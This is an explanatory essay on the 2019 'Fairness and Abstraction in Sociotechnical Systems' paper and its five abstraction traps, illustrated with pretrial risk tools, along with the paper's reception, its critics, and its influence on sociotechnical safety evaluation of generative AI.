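# The abstraction-traps paper by Selbst, Vertesi and colleagues and its influence on AI evaluation

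## The abstraction error and the five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* is a paper by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd, Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi about a mistake that computer scientists can make when they try to build fair software. It appeared at the second annual ACM conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (then called FAT*, now FAccT), held in Atlanta in January 2019. Selbst and his colleagues argue that fairness belongs to social institutions such as courts and workplaces, and that software inside such an institution cannot be fair on its own. They describe five "traps" that researchers fall into when they forget this.

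Selbst and colleagues criticized fair-ML, short for fairness-aware machine learning, as members of the field. Its researchers try to build fairness into machine-learning models, usually by defining fairness mathematically and then training or adjusting a model to satisfy the definition. Two of the group, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped write an early and widely used paper on measuring and removing bias in training data, and the 2019 paper uses that work several times as an example of the habits it criticizes.

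The remedies come from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist, works in this field; her profile at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists NASA's robotic spacecraft teams as her main subject. In *Seizing the Digital* (2016), she complained that STS was slow to build the theory it needed for digital systems. All five authors signed the 2019 paper, and they do not state who wrote which part. In CNTR's *Participatory design, human-AI systems, and imaginaries* (2025), a blog post from a center at Brown University, a one-time coauthor of Vertesi jokes that she is the reason they can mention the STS theorist Bruno Latour and "almost know what I'm saying", but this small hint is no basis for crediting her with the argument.

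### Why a tool cannot be fair by itself

Abstraction, in computer science, means describing a system by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leaving out everything else. Selbst, Vertesi and colleagues use pretrial risk assessment as their running example. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial, has to pay bail, or stays in jail. In many American courts the judge first sees a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Kentucky's 2011 tool, reproduced in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), consisted of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified means of support added one. The total put the defendant in a low, moderate or high risk category, and the judge saw only the category. An abstract description of this tool covers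 the twelve answers, the three possible categories and the scoring rule that connects them, but leaves out the judge, the jail and the police who made the arrest.

The argument against calling such a tool fair has four steps:

1. A performance metric, such as accuracy, describes a whole system from its inputs to its outputs.
2. A technical tool is only a subsystem of the court or company that uses it.
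3. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice or employment.
4. A researcher who measures fairness on the tool alone has therefore applied the word to the wrong object.

Selbst and colleagues argue that treating fairness as a property of technology apart from its social context is a category error, or more specifically an "abstraction error". The right object of analysis is the sociotechnical system, meaning the people, institutions and technology that must all work for the technology to do its job.

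The argument depends mostly on the third step. Someone could accept the first two and still hold that a tool has its own fairness, just as an engine has the same horsepower in any car. Selbst and colleagues answer this objection under the formalism trap, and their answer depends on what "fairness" means.

Selbst and colleagues describe abstraction as essential to computer science. They want researchers to draw the abstraction boundary, the line between what an analysis counts as part of the system and what it leaves out, so that it includes some of the people involved. They call most individual fair-ML papers "excellent on their own terms" but criticize the method the papers share.

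The five traps are ways of making the abstraction error. Selbst and colleagues define each one as a failure by the researcher and pair it with an idea from science and technology studies.

| Trap | The failure | Remedy from STS |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Not modelling the whole system in which fairness has to hold | Heterogeneous engineering |
| Portability | Not seeing that a tool built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another | User scripts |
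| Formalism | Not accounting for the full meaning of fairness, which no formula can settle | Interpretive flexibility and closure |
| Ripple effect | Not seeing how a new tool changes the behavior and values of the system it enters | Reinforcement politics and reactivity |
| Solutionism | Not recognizing that the best answer may involve no technology | The decision not to build |

### Framing: the judge outside the model

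"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" distinguishes three frames. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks only how well the model's outputs match the labels in the data, and fairness does not come up. In the data frame, the researcher also examines the inputs and outputs themselves and can ask, for instance, whether the training data are racially biased. Most fair-ML work uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the human decisions around the model.

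The widest frame matters because a court's decisions can differ from the tool's recommendations. A vendor might guarantee that, with certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity will stay below some percentage. That guarantee depends on judges following the recommendations. A judge who sometimes departs from them has in effect moved the thresholds, and one who does so more often for one group than for another may make the guarantee entirely invalid.

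Suppose a tool flags 20 of 100 defendants as high risk in each of two groups, A and B, so its own disparity is zero. The judge releases everyone the tool did not flag, along with half of the flagged defendants in group A and a tenth of those in group B. That leaves 10 people from group A in jail and 18 from group B. In general, if the tool flags a share *f* of each group and the judge releases shares *a* and *b* of those flagged, the gap between the two detention rates is *f* × (*a* − *b*), here 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 8 percentage points. An evaluator could not learn *a* or *b* from the tool's code or test results.

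The arithmetic proves only that equal treatment by the tool does not guarantee equal treatment by the court, which is a weaker claim than the paper's. It leaves open whether "fair" can have a meaning for a tool, since the court's treatment would also have been equal if the judge had released the same share of both groups.

Research on real courts supports this. In the RAND report *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. So the judges contributed to the disparity, as one would expect from the framing trap, and a study of the tool alone would have missed their contribution.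 But the finding also suggests that courts could reduce disparities by relying on such tools more, which is somewhat encouraging for the people who build them.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, draw a distinction much like the one between frames. They ask how well a tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided judge, and what happens when a judge uses it. They stress that answering one question does not settle the others. One study they review, of sentencing in Virginia, found that judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, a pattern similar to the invented judge example above.

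As a remedy, Selbst, Vertesi and colleagues propose what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", which means designing the human and technical parts of a system at the same time. They give the example of a cell phone, which cannot make a call without network companies, regulators and standards bodies. They acknowledge that nobody can model everything, and that including the entire network of people and things would lose the benefits of abstraction. They therefore advise putting at least one social element inside the boundary along with the technical one, and telling readers where the boundary lies. How much further the boundary should reach became a matter of dispute. Even one social element can be hard to model. Anwar and colleagues studied how often judges followed the tool, and the characteristics of the judges they observed left half of the variation unexplained.

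### Portability: the right model in the wrong court

A team that does include the judge within the system's boundary ends up with a model of judges in a particular court. Using that model somewhere else is the portability trap, and a researcher who framed the original problem well can still fall into it.

Programmers learn early to value reusable code, and machine learning encourages this. The field sorts problems by type of task, so predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance all count as "binary classification" and can be handled with the same software. Fair-ML inherited this approach, and many of its papers treat a definition of fairness as a module that can be added to any model. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" singles out one well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper" for any classifier.

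Such modules rest on assumptions that hold only in some places. One is that the recorded data are close enough to the facts that matter. A pretrial tool may use arrests as a record of crimes, for example, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that recorded crime depends partly on the resources a place gives to law enforcement. A tool that works in one county may therefore fail in another. Computer scientists have techniques for adapting a model to new data, such as domain adaptation and transfer learning, but these represent a new setting only as a shift in the statistics of features and labels. Selbst and colleagues do not think such a shift can express differences in, say, what communities consider fair.

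The matching idea in STS is the user "script", the pattern of use that a designer builds into an object. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich developed it by studying French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. Their engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people there metered and paid for electricity. Software labeled "fair" has a script too, and the label encourages others to reuse the code without checking whether the script still works. The practical advice is only to write down the software's intended uses and limits.

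### Formalism: what a formula leaves out

Even if a model includes the judge and is used only in the county it was made for, its builders still have to decide what "fair" means. The formalism trap is assuming that a formula can settle this.

One difficulty is that reasonable formulas for fairness conflict. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, had unequal error rates for different racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate across groups. A second invented example shows how both could be right. Take two groups of 100 defendants, of whom 50 in the first and 20 in the second would reoffend. A tool flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 20 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags would reoffend, and it catches 60 percent of those who would. Yet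 among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly flags 40 percent in the first group (20 of 50) and 10 percent in the second (8 of 80). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the groups.

A mathematical proof can show that fairness measures conflict, but it cannot determine which one to give up. Selbst and colleagues think the choice has to depend on the setting. A résumé screen that lets through a few weak candidates wastes some of an employer's interview time. A risk score that wrongly flags defendants keeps people in jail, so false positives may matter most there.

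The other difficulty is more fundamental. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a social property, and they give three reasons why a formula may fail to capture it at all. Fairness is partly procedural, because the law forbids firing someone for their race but may allow firing the same person for another reason, although the outcome is identical. It is contextual, because people draw distinctions all the time and only a culture's history makes some of them wrongful. It is also contestable, because courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as fair. A developer who fixes one definition in code therefore takes a side in that dispute, usually without telling anyone.

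The American "80 percent rule" in employment law shows what abstraction leaves out. Under this guideline, a hiring test raises suspicion if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Fair-ML researchers turned the threshold into a measure of bias, but a program that checks the ratio carries out only the first step of the legal procedure. The employer can then show that the test is job-related and a business necessity, and the plaintiff can answer that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

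Selbst, Vertesi and colleagues still see a use for mathematical definitions of fairness, but they suggest treating each one as an answer to some group's problem. They draw on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work on the social construction of technology, which describes a period of "interpretive flexibility" when different groups disagree about what a new technology is for. "Closure" comes when the relevant groups regard the problem as solved, either because someone solved it or because someone redefined it to fit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues fear that fairness will reach closure in the second way, with computer scientists agreeing that a system is fair if it contains a mathematical model of fairness, while the people the system sends to jail have no say.

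Vertesi described the remedy more concretely when she discussed the paper with the Princeton Alumni Weekly. She said that someone building a tool for judges should work with an actual court, or with groups of offenders and their advocates, "because that's where your notion of what fairness is will be challenged."

### Ripple effects: the court changes

A researcher who avoids the framing trap by including the judge in the model can still fall into the ripple effect trap by overlooking how the tool changes the judge's behavior. A team could measure exactly how judges decide today, build that into the model, and find it out of date a year after launch. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's intrusion, and their response in the first month may not last.

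A tool can also change what a court is trying to do. Risk scores used at sentencing estimate how dangerous a defendant is, which bears on one purpose of punishment, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven recognized purposes, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A judge who has a score for only one of these purposes may come to give it more weight.

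STS has identified several patterns to watch for. "Reinforcement politics" is the computer scientist Rob Kling's name for the way existing groups use a new technology to defend or extend their power. When two similar hospitals brought in CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle over authority between radiologists and technicians. "Reactivity" means that people change their behavior in response to measurement. COMPAS relied in part on a questionnaire that asked, among other things, how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested. Some defendants would have reason to lie, and a tool that assumes honest answers would then make errors. New groups can also take over a tool for new ends. For example, a county might adopt a score in order to jail fewer people, and the winners of the next election might use it to jail more.

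McKay reports a real case from Kentucky, studied by the economist Alex Albright. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring did not change. Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought the new recommendation and a score of 14 did not. Release without money bail rose by 50 percent for defendants just below the cut-off and did not change for those just above it. Albright attributes the rise to the recommendation giving judges someone to share the blame with if a release went badly. The case is only a loose example of the ripple effect trap, because a statute caused the change and the score was already in use. But it shows that the same score can lead to quite different decisions, depending on the incentives judges face.

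Elsewhere, the measured ripple effects have been small. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they see little sign that judges rely on them too heavily. The Virginia study found that the algorithm's influence shrank over time. But these studies measure decisions and reoffending, so they would not detect a change in how judges understand their own role.

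### Solutionism, and a checklist in reverse

A researcher falls into the solutionism trap by never asking whether there should be a tool at all. The other four traps all assume that there will be one. A researcher who starts from the technology and considers more of its surroundings at each step may, at best, produce useful claims about fairness, but will never compare the tool with having no tool.

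"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes two situations in which modelling will not help. In one, people still disagree about what fairness requires, and a definition fixed in code cannot change with the debate. In the other, the system is too complex to model or depends on things that nobody can measure. Among other questions about a pretrial tool, Selbst and colleagues ask whether "failure to appear" is in practice a proxy for being poor. Kentucky's questionnaire gives some support to that concern, since it added points for lacking a stable local address or a verified means of support. Vertesi told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that solutionism came first among the traps, and gave the popularity of apps that help people turn off their phones as an everyday example.

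The remedy here is a willingness to shelve the project, and the paper's closing checklist puts that choice at the start. It takes the traps in reverse order, so that a team considering a pretrial tool would proceed roughly as follows:

1. **Solutionism.** Ask whether a risk tool suits the goal, which the authors take to be less pretrial detention. Compare it with what judges do now and with other policies, such as a presumption of release for people with nonviolent charges.
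2. **Ripple effect.** Ask whether the problem will stay the same once the tool is in use, and run a pilot study to find out how judges respond.
3. **Formalism.** Ask whether the design leaves room for procedure and dispute, for example through a model that people can interpret and a formal chance for the defense lawyer to challenge the score.
4. **Portability.** Check the tool's assumptions against this court, and expect any off-the-shelf algorithm to need changes, even one with a "fairness-aware" label.
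5. **Framing.** Make sure that the fairness criterion applies to the decision that matters, which is detention or release and not the risk score, and that the outcome the tool predicts is the one the data record.

A team may stop at any of these five questions. If the answer to the second is bad, the team returns to the first. Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that the first question is sometimes already settled, as in Pennsylvania, where state law required a risk tool for sentencing. The team should then work through the other four.

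Researchers have since run a study like the pilot suggested in the second step, a randomized trial of a widely used pretrial score called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges made some decisions with the score and others without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, found that the score had little effect on racial differences in the judges' decisions but appeared to widen an existing gap between men and women. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who call the study the first field trial of its kind, report that the later results cover 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendation 70 percent of the time, yet their rates of wrongful detention and wrongful release did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score, for either sex or across racial groups. A county with that result would have good reason to return to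 the first question and consider other policies.

Selbst and colleagues recognize that many fair-ML researchers work far from any courtroom and have no domain expert to consult. They ask only that these researchers model some of the human behavior around the tool, or at least state clearly in which settings their results hold.

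## Social context in fairness research: citations, extensions and objections

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" soon became a standard reference in at least one part of its field. The best measurement comes from *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), in which Laufer, Jain and colleagues studied the 224 papers and abstracts that the conference published from 2018 to 2021. They built a citation network from these papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them.

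An algorithm then divided the network into "communities" of papers with many citations among themselves. It looked for the division with the highest modularity, which is the fraction of citations that stay inside communities minus the fraction expected if citations were random. A citation from a much-cited paper to an obscure one counted for more than the reverse, because it is less likely to occur by chance. Laufer and colleagues named each community after reading the titles in it. The 2019 paper was the most cited in the community they called "Social Science, Ethics, Accountability". The most cited in "Fairness and ML" was a paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The citation links therefore placed the 2019 paper among work on ethics and accountability rather than among the technical work it set out to reform.

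The ranking is rough because one of the two citation databases stopped before the 2021 conference and the other missed many links. Laufer and colleagues call the community a "catch-all" and give the paper's rank without a count.

They also read and classified the conference papers, where the influence is harder to see. Most of the fairness research still compared outcomes between groups, and little of it dealt with procedure. Of the 75 papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset, 13 used the COMPAS data. But some of this work came out before the 2019 paper, and two years is a short time for a field to change its methods.

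### Three grades of use

Some authors cite the paper in passing, some borrow its definitions, and a few build arguments that would fail without the traps.

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Rediet Abebe and colleagues cite the abstraction-traps paper as one of twelve references for a single claim, that justice requires addressing the social, economic and political roots of a problem, "not optimizing around them". Selbst and colleagues asked for less than that. They wanted designers to model part of the court and to consider building nothing, and they presented this as "constructive reform" of fair-ML. A reader who knew the paper only from this citation might think they opposed the field.

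*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) repeats the definitions of all five traps nearly word for word. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), which covers search engines, recommenders and similar systems, has a section headed "Beware Abstraction Traps". The section adds the example of sexism and anti-Black racism, which the technical literature treats as "group fairness" problems although different legal and social processes have sustained them. The example is useful, but the section presents the traps as a caution and doesn't build an argument on them.

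*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) relies more heavily on the traps. The research it criticizes treats fairness and accuracy as two quantities and studies how much of one a model must give up to gain some of the other. The paper argues that this setup is an instance of the framing trap, and that trying to solve the problem with mathematics is solutionism. Much of this criticism would fail if the framing trap were not a mistake. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) relies on the traps in a similar way when it applies them to AI safety and other subfields.

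The most developed extension is *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025). It divides the sociotechnical frame into an operational frame (the people who run the tool), an organisational frame (the management and procedures around them) and an institutional frame (laws and norms). It defines a "misabstraction" as a description that leaves out something critical and causes problems when the resulting product is used in its intended setting.

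De Troya and colleagues examined a Dutch public employment agency's tender for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. Six of the 17 tender documents described the system. They set no minimum standard of performance and gave jobseekers no way to complain. Caseworkers could give feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether the software would show them the reasons for a match. The documents cited data protection law at length but never mentioned anti-discrimination law. Since nobody had built the system yet, De Troya and colleagues could point only to omissions and to harms that might follow.

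The new frames draw partly on the 2019 paper, but much of their content comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a matter of monitoring and control across technology, staff and institutions. They also blur the paper's distinction between the algorithmic frame and the data frame. The work introducing them attributes to Selbst and colleagues the view that most early fairness research used the algorithmic frame, whereas the 2019 paper places that research in the data frame.

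### What counts as social context

Selbst and colleagues (2019) give examples of the social context they want researchers to include, such as local incentives, decision-making cultures and regulatory systems, but they never define it. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, cite the paper and object to this vagueness. They point out that different authors write of the "sociotechnical puzzle" (Selbst and colleagues' phrase), "complex social reality" and "the broader context". They think the lack of a clear definition is one reason why engineers leave context out.

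Their own definition comes from complexity science. A complex adaptive system, such as an ant colony, has many parts that respond to their own surroundings without information about the whole, and change as they do so. Martin and colleagues, following the sociologist Walter Buckley, treat society as such a system and sort its parts into agents, precepts and artifacts. Agents are things that process information and act, such as a judge, a company or a machine-learning system. Precepts are the internal rules that drive agents, including beliefs, values and stereotypes. Artifacts are what agents produce, such as laws, data and software.

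In a pretrial court, for example, a judge (an agent) might believe that poor defendants tend to flee (a precept) and issue bail orders (artifacts) that those defendants cannot pay. The defendants then stay in jail, so the judge never learns whether they would have fled, and seeing a jail full of poor people may even strengthen the belief. Martin and colleagues most want designers to notice this kind of feedback.

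The next step concerns one kind of precept, the "causal theory", a person's belief about what causes a problem. Nobody's theory is complete, because nobody sees the whole system. Product teams nevertheless use their own theories to decide what to build, often without stating them. Martin and colleagues propose "collaborative causal theory formation", in which the team works with the people its product will affect to state, compare and combine their theories, preferably before anyone has chosen a dataset or a type of model.

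They recommend community-based system dynamics for the practical work. Jay Forrester developed system dynamics in the 1950s to simulate feedback in supply chains. When he later modelled cities, critics complained that he had built in his own assumptions and ignored those of residents, and practitioners responded with participatory versions of the method. In the community-based version, participants learn to build the models themselves. They draw a diagram of causes and effects, then specify which quantities accumulate ("stocks") and what increases or reduces them ("flows").

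Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of lending. The number of borrowers at time *t* is

*O*(*t*) = *O*₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (*r* − *p* − *f*) d*s*

where *O*₀ is the starting number, *r* is the rate at which people receive loans, *p* the rate at which they pay them off and *f* the rate at which they default. The payoff rate is *p* = *O* × *x* / *y*, where *x* is the probability of repayment and *y* the average length of a loan. With 100 borrowers, a repayment probability of 0.8 and five-year loans, 16 people a year pay off their debt. With ten-year loans, 8 do.

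A simulation followed two groups for 20 years, one with a repayment probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.6. In year 10 the lender either halved the credit score it required or gave longer loans to people with lower scores. Both policies earned the lender almost the same profit. Halving the required score widened the gap between the groups' average credit scores, while longer loans raised both averages and raised the weaker group's more.

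The illustration is a good demonstration that two equally profitable policies can treat groups differently, but it does not show that the lower threshold caused the harm. Credit scores followed almost the same paths when the lender changed nothing, so the threshold mostly failed to close a gap that was widening anyway. Martin and colleagues also chose the illustration's causal links and starting values themselves, so it cannot test whether involving a community leads to fairer products. They acknowledge that they have no method for involving communities at the scale of a global company, and they warn that a precise model of a marginalized group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them.

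### Where the boundary stops

Even with a definition of context, an analyst must decide how much of it to include. If the fairness of a risk score depends on the court, the court's fairness may depend on the police, and theirs on housing and schools. An analyst cannot follow every link, and stopping early abstracts away something that matters.

In the 2019 paper, Selbst and colleagues reply that including even one social element inside the boundary improves the results. This makes the task manageable but doesn't help a team choose the element. A team that models the judge has followed the advice but may still miss bias in the arrests. Selbst and colleagues also warn, in discussing solutionism, that where information is lacking "approximations are as likely to make things worse as better". That fits poorly with their confidence that one social element will help, since information about courts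 is nearly always incomplete.

System dynamics has a more definite stopping rule: model a problem, not the whole system. Participants draw a graph of how some quantity has changed and how they would like it to change, and the model includes whatever they need to explain the difference. This ends the regress, but people can still disagree about which graph to draw. A lender might plot profits, while borrowers might prefer to plot their financial well-being. Martin and colleagues accept this, which is why they want the people affected to help choose.

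*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) also ties the boundary to a purpose. An abstraction is "grounded" if its makers choose deliberately what to keep and drop, given where they will use it. It is "ungrounded" if it removes details critical to what they are modelling, so that it fails at its stated goal or disadvantages some people. The paper's first example is a university assignment on predicting insurance risk from medical records. Students had to delete patients whose data looked anomalous, and the three authors recognized themselves among the kinds of people they were deleting. The assignment asked them to discuss the harm this might do but still had them continue with the reduced data.

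The authors used autoethnography, analyzing their own experience through 16 hours of recorded conversation. This evidence can show how a habit of abstraction feels to the people it harms, but not how common the experience is. Like the 2019 paper, theirs opens in an introductory programming class, but it takes its account of abstraction in computing from a 2007 article by Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute. They present their argument as a criticism of research culture, not as a reply to the traps.

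"Ungrounded abstraction" and "misabstraction" are similar ideas with a shared weakness. Both are used to criticize the omission of critical details, but people often learn which details were critical only after something has gone wrong. The Dutch tender shows how hard these are to identify in advance. De Troya and colleagues say the tender already covered people as well as software, as the 2019 paper recommends, yet they still found gaps in every frame. They attribute this to nobody involved knowing exactly what the others know. They offer their framework to help experts look for such gaps, and admit that it will not reveal them all.

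### Whether more context means more formalism

Enlarging the model may also lead back into the formalism trap. The lending simulation reduces everything that affects a person's ability to repay, including income and education, to one probability. It then reports each group's result as an average credit score. The gap between two averages is a mathematical measure of fairness, much like those Selbst and colleagues criticized.

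*Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, argues that algorithms will carry existing inequities forward as long as researchers frame fairness through models of cause and effect, a criticism that would apply here. De Troya and colleagues doubt that any static representation can capture context. They follow Paul Dourish, who argued that people continually renegotiate what counts as relevant.

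Martin and colleagues have a partial defence, since their participants are supposed to argue about what fairness means rather than leave it to a formula, and a diagram gives them something definite to disagree with. The danger returns when the modelling sessions end, because Martin and colleagues want the resulting theory to inform the requirements document that engineers use to design the product. One version of the argument then goes into the code. They want the exercise to continue through every phase of development, but this helps only if the company is willing to rebuild what it has already made.

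*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) calls for a change of method, from "formal" to "substantive" algorithmic fairness. Its criticism that mathematical evaluations often miss an algorithm's real effects closely resembles one in the 2019 abstraction-traps paper. But it cites a 2020 paper by Ben Green and Salomé Viljoen for that point, so the resemblance alone is poor evidence that the 2019 paper influenced it.

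A purely social approach can fail too. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) reviews 310 articles and questions the assumptions of both the technical researchers and their critics. One of its examples is a law that tries to prevent discrimination by forbidding organizations to collect data on gender or ethnicity, even though the usual technical methods need those data to detect discrimination. Dolata and colleagues criticize assumptions across this literature rather than the 2019 paper in particular, and they agree with its main recommendation. They call fairness "an inherently social concept" and want people to design the social and technical parts together. But they count both technical and social sources of unfairness, so they allow more for faults in the tool itself.

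### Whether a prediction tool can be fair

The premise that fairness is a property of the court, not the tool, has defenders outside science and technology studies. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness. On this view, a prediction's effects depend on how people use it, so COMPAS scores lead to discrimination only when judges act on them. Yet according to the paper's subtitle, fairness requires "more than a fair prediction model", which suggests that a model can itself be fair.

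The philosopher Brian Hedden assumes that an algorithm's fairness can be judged apart from its social context. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people in different rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm reads the bias and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. Hedden argues that this algorithm is plainly fair and that no other could do better, although it can violate almost all the popular statistical criteria of fairness at once.

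Suppose that two rooms each hold 100 people, and each person has a coin. In room A, half of the coins have an 80 percent chance of landing heads and the other half have a 20 percent chance. In room B, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. About 50 coins land heads in each room. Of the 50 or so that land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for about 10 in room A and 20 in room B. The false positive rate is twice as high in room B, yet the algorithm has done nothing unfair to anyone there.

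Hedden criticizes the statistical criteria, not the 2019 paper, but his example also counts against the category-error premise. Nobody in it uses the predictions to make decisions, yet it still seems meaningful to call the algorithm fair.

Selbst and colleagues could answer that the coin example leaves out everything that makes fairness difficult. The algorithm has access to each coin's true bias, whereas an arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol. Nobody in the example has been mistreated because of the room they are in. Calling the algorithm fair may then mean little more than that its predictions are accurate and don't depend on the room.

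A defender of tool-level fairness could reply that people often describe an object by what it tends to do. A poison is poisonous even in a sealed bottle. Likewise, a risk score that added points for a defendant's race would be unfair before any judge had seen it. This reply seems right for extreme cases but works less well for ordinary risk scores, whose effects vary with the judge, as Anwar and colleagues found.

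Part of the disagreement may be about words. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), written before the traps paper, argues that fair-ML researchers use "fairness" as a placeholder for a variety of egalitarian considerations. If so, a researcher who calls a model fair may just mean that it satisfies one of them. This is a category error only if someone then takes the label to mean that the court is fair. The framing trap remains a problem either way, because a court can use a fair tool and still be unfair.

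## Sociotechnical evaluation of generative AI

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, argues that tests of a system's outputs cannot establish that it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and under what circumstances. Selbst and colleagues had made a similar argument about courts, though they focused on fairness and design rather than safety and testing. A pretrial risk score is used for one purpose, and an analyst can visit the court to study the people around it. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, has no such fixed setting. The same chatbot may explain a drug label to one person and write a fake news story for another.

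In 2019, Selbst and colleagues thought that calling a tool fair was a category error. Weidinger and colleagues make the milder claim that tests of the tool alone are "critical, but insufficient", and they treat the results as early signs of possible harm. Someone who agrees with Hedden that an algorithm can itself be fair or unfair could accept this claim.

### Misinformation in three layers

The DeepMind framework sorts evaluations into three layers by how much context they include. Capability evaluation tests the AI system or its parts, such as the training data, in isolation. Human interaction evaluation studies people as they use the system or see what it produces. Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only after many people have adopted the system.

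Weidinger and colleagues work through misinformation as an example. In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped.

At the capability layer, an evaluator can measure how often a system's statements are false by checking them against a source such as Wikipedia or by using a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, measures how often a model repeats falsehoods learned from human writing. But falsity is a poor guide to harm, since some false content, such as a video of a cat scuba diving, would deceive few people. An evaluator can also score how realistic an image looks, though critics say some automated scores match human judgments poorly.

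Testing whether the Pentagon picture would fool anyone requires human participants. Experimenters can ask people to tell real images from synthetic ones, or measure their opinions before and after they read AI-written propaganda. Such studies can reveal effects that inspecting outputs would not. For example, there is evidence that labeling some content as fake makes people more inclined to believe unlabeled content. Adding warning labels might therefore mislead some readers more, a problem close to the ripple effect trap.

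The dip in the stock market belongs to the systemic layer because it depended on newsrooms and traders as well as the picture. At this layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or the amount of false synthetic content in circulation. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with more and less access to an AI system. Such evidence is noisy and often arrives too late to affect the system that caused the harm.

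Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Before a system is released, they can study how people respond to similar technology or forecast the system's effects on jobs. If nobody knows yet what a system will be used for, Weidinger and colleagues suggest imagining applications, beginning with the riskiest, and mapping the steps a user would take in each. They add that this cannot replace monitoring real use. Imagining applications is also a weaker remedy than Vertesi's advice to work with an actual court, because an imagined user cannot object to the evaluator's assumptions.

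### What evaluators were testing in 2023

The same group collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a blog post about the work, that 85.6 percent of the evaluations tested capabilities. The rest looked beyond the system itself, with 9.1 percent studying human interaction and 5.3 percent studying systemic impact. Three-quarters of the evaluations covered text. Four covered audio, and the group found none for video.

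In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise by systematically searching English-language publications from January 2018 to mid-December 2023. They classified more than 200 evaluations and found the same imbalance. Studies of people and institutions were more common for some risks, including environmental damage and loss of human autonomy.

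These figures are counts of publications, so a quick benchmark has the same weight as a year of fieldwork. They may also understate the work on human interaction, because companies seldom publish their user tests. They cover a period before most of today's systems existed.

Later authors describe some change since then, but not a reversal. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that most evaluations still test a model's responses to individual prompts. It also finds that human participation is growing, and that studies involving human data make up about nine percent of papers at top computer science venues. That figure is a share of all papers, so its similarity to the 9.1 percent above is a coincidence. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) still called benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation.

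### What the framework took from the 2019 paper

Weidinger and colleagues cite "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" three times. They credit it and three other works with identifying a "sociotechnical gap", which arises when evaluators judge safety from technical components alone. They cite it alone for its definition of a sociotechnical system, and cite it again when warning that reusing an evaluation outside its intended context may do more harm than good.

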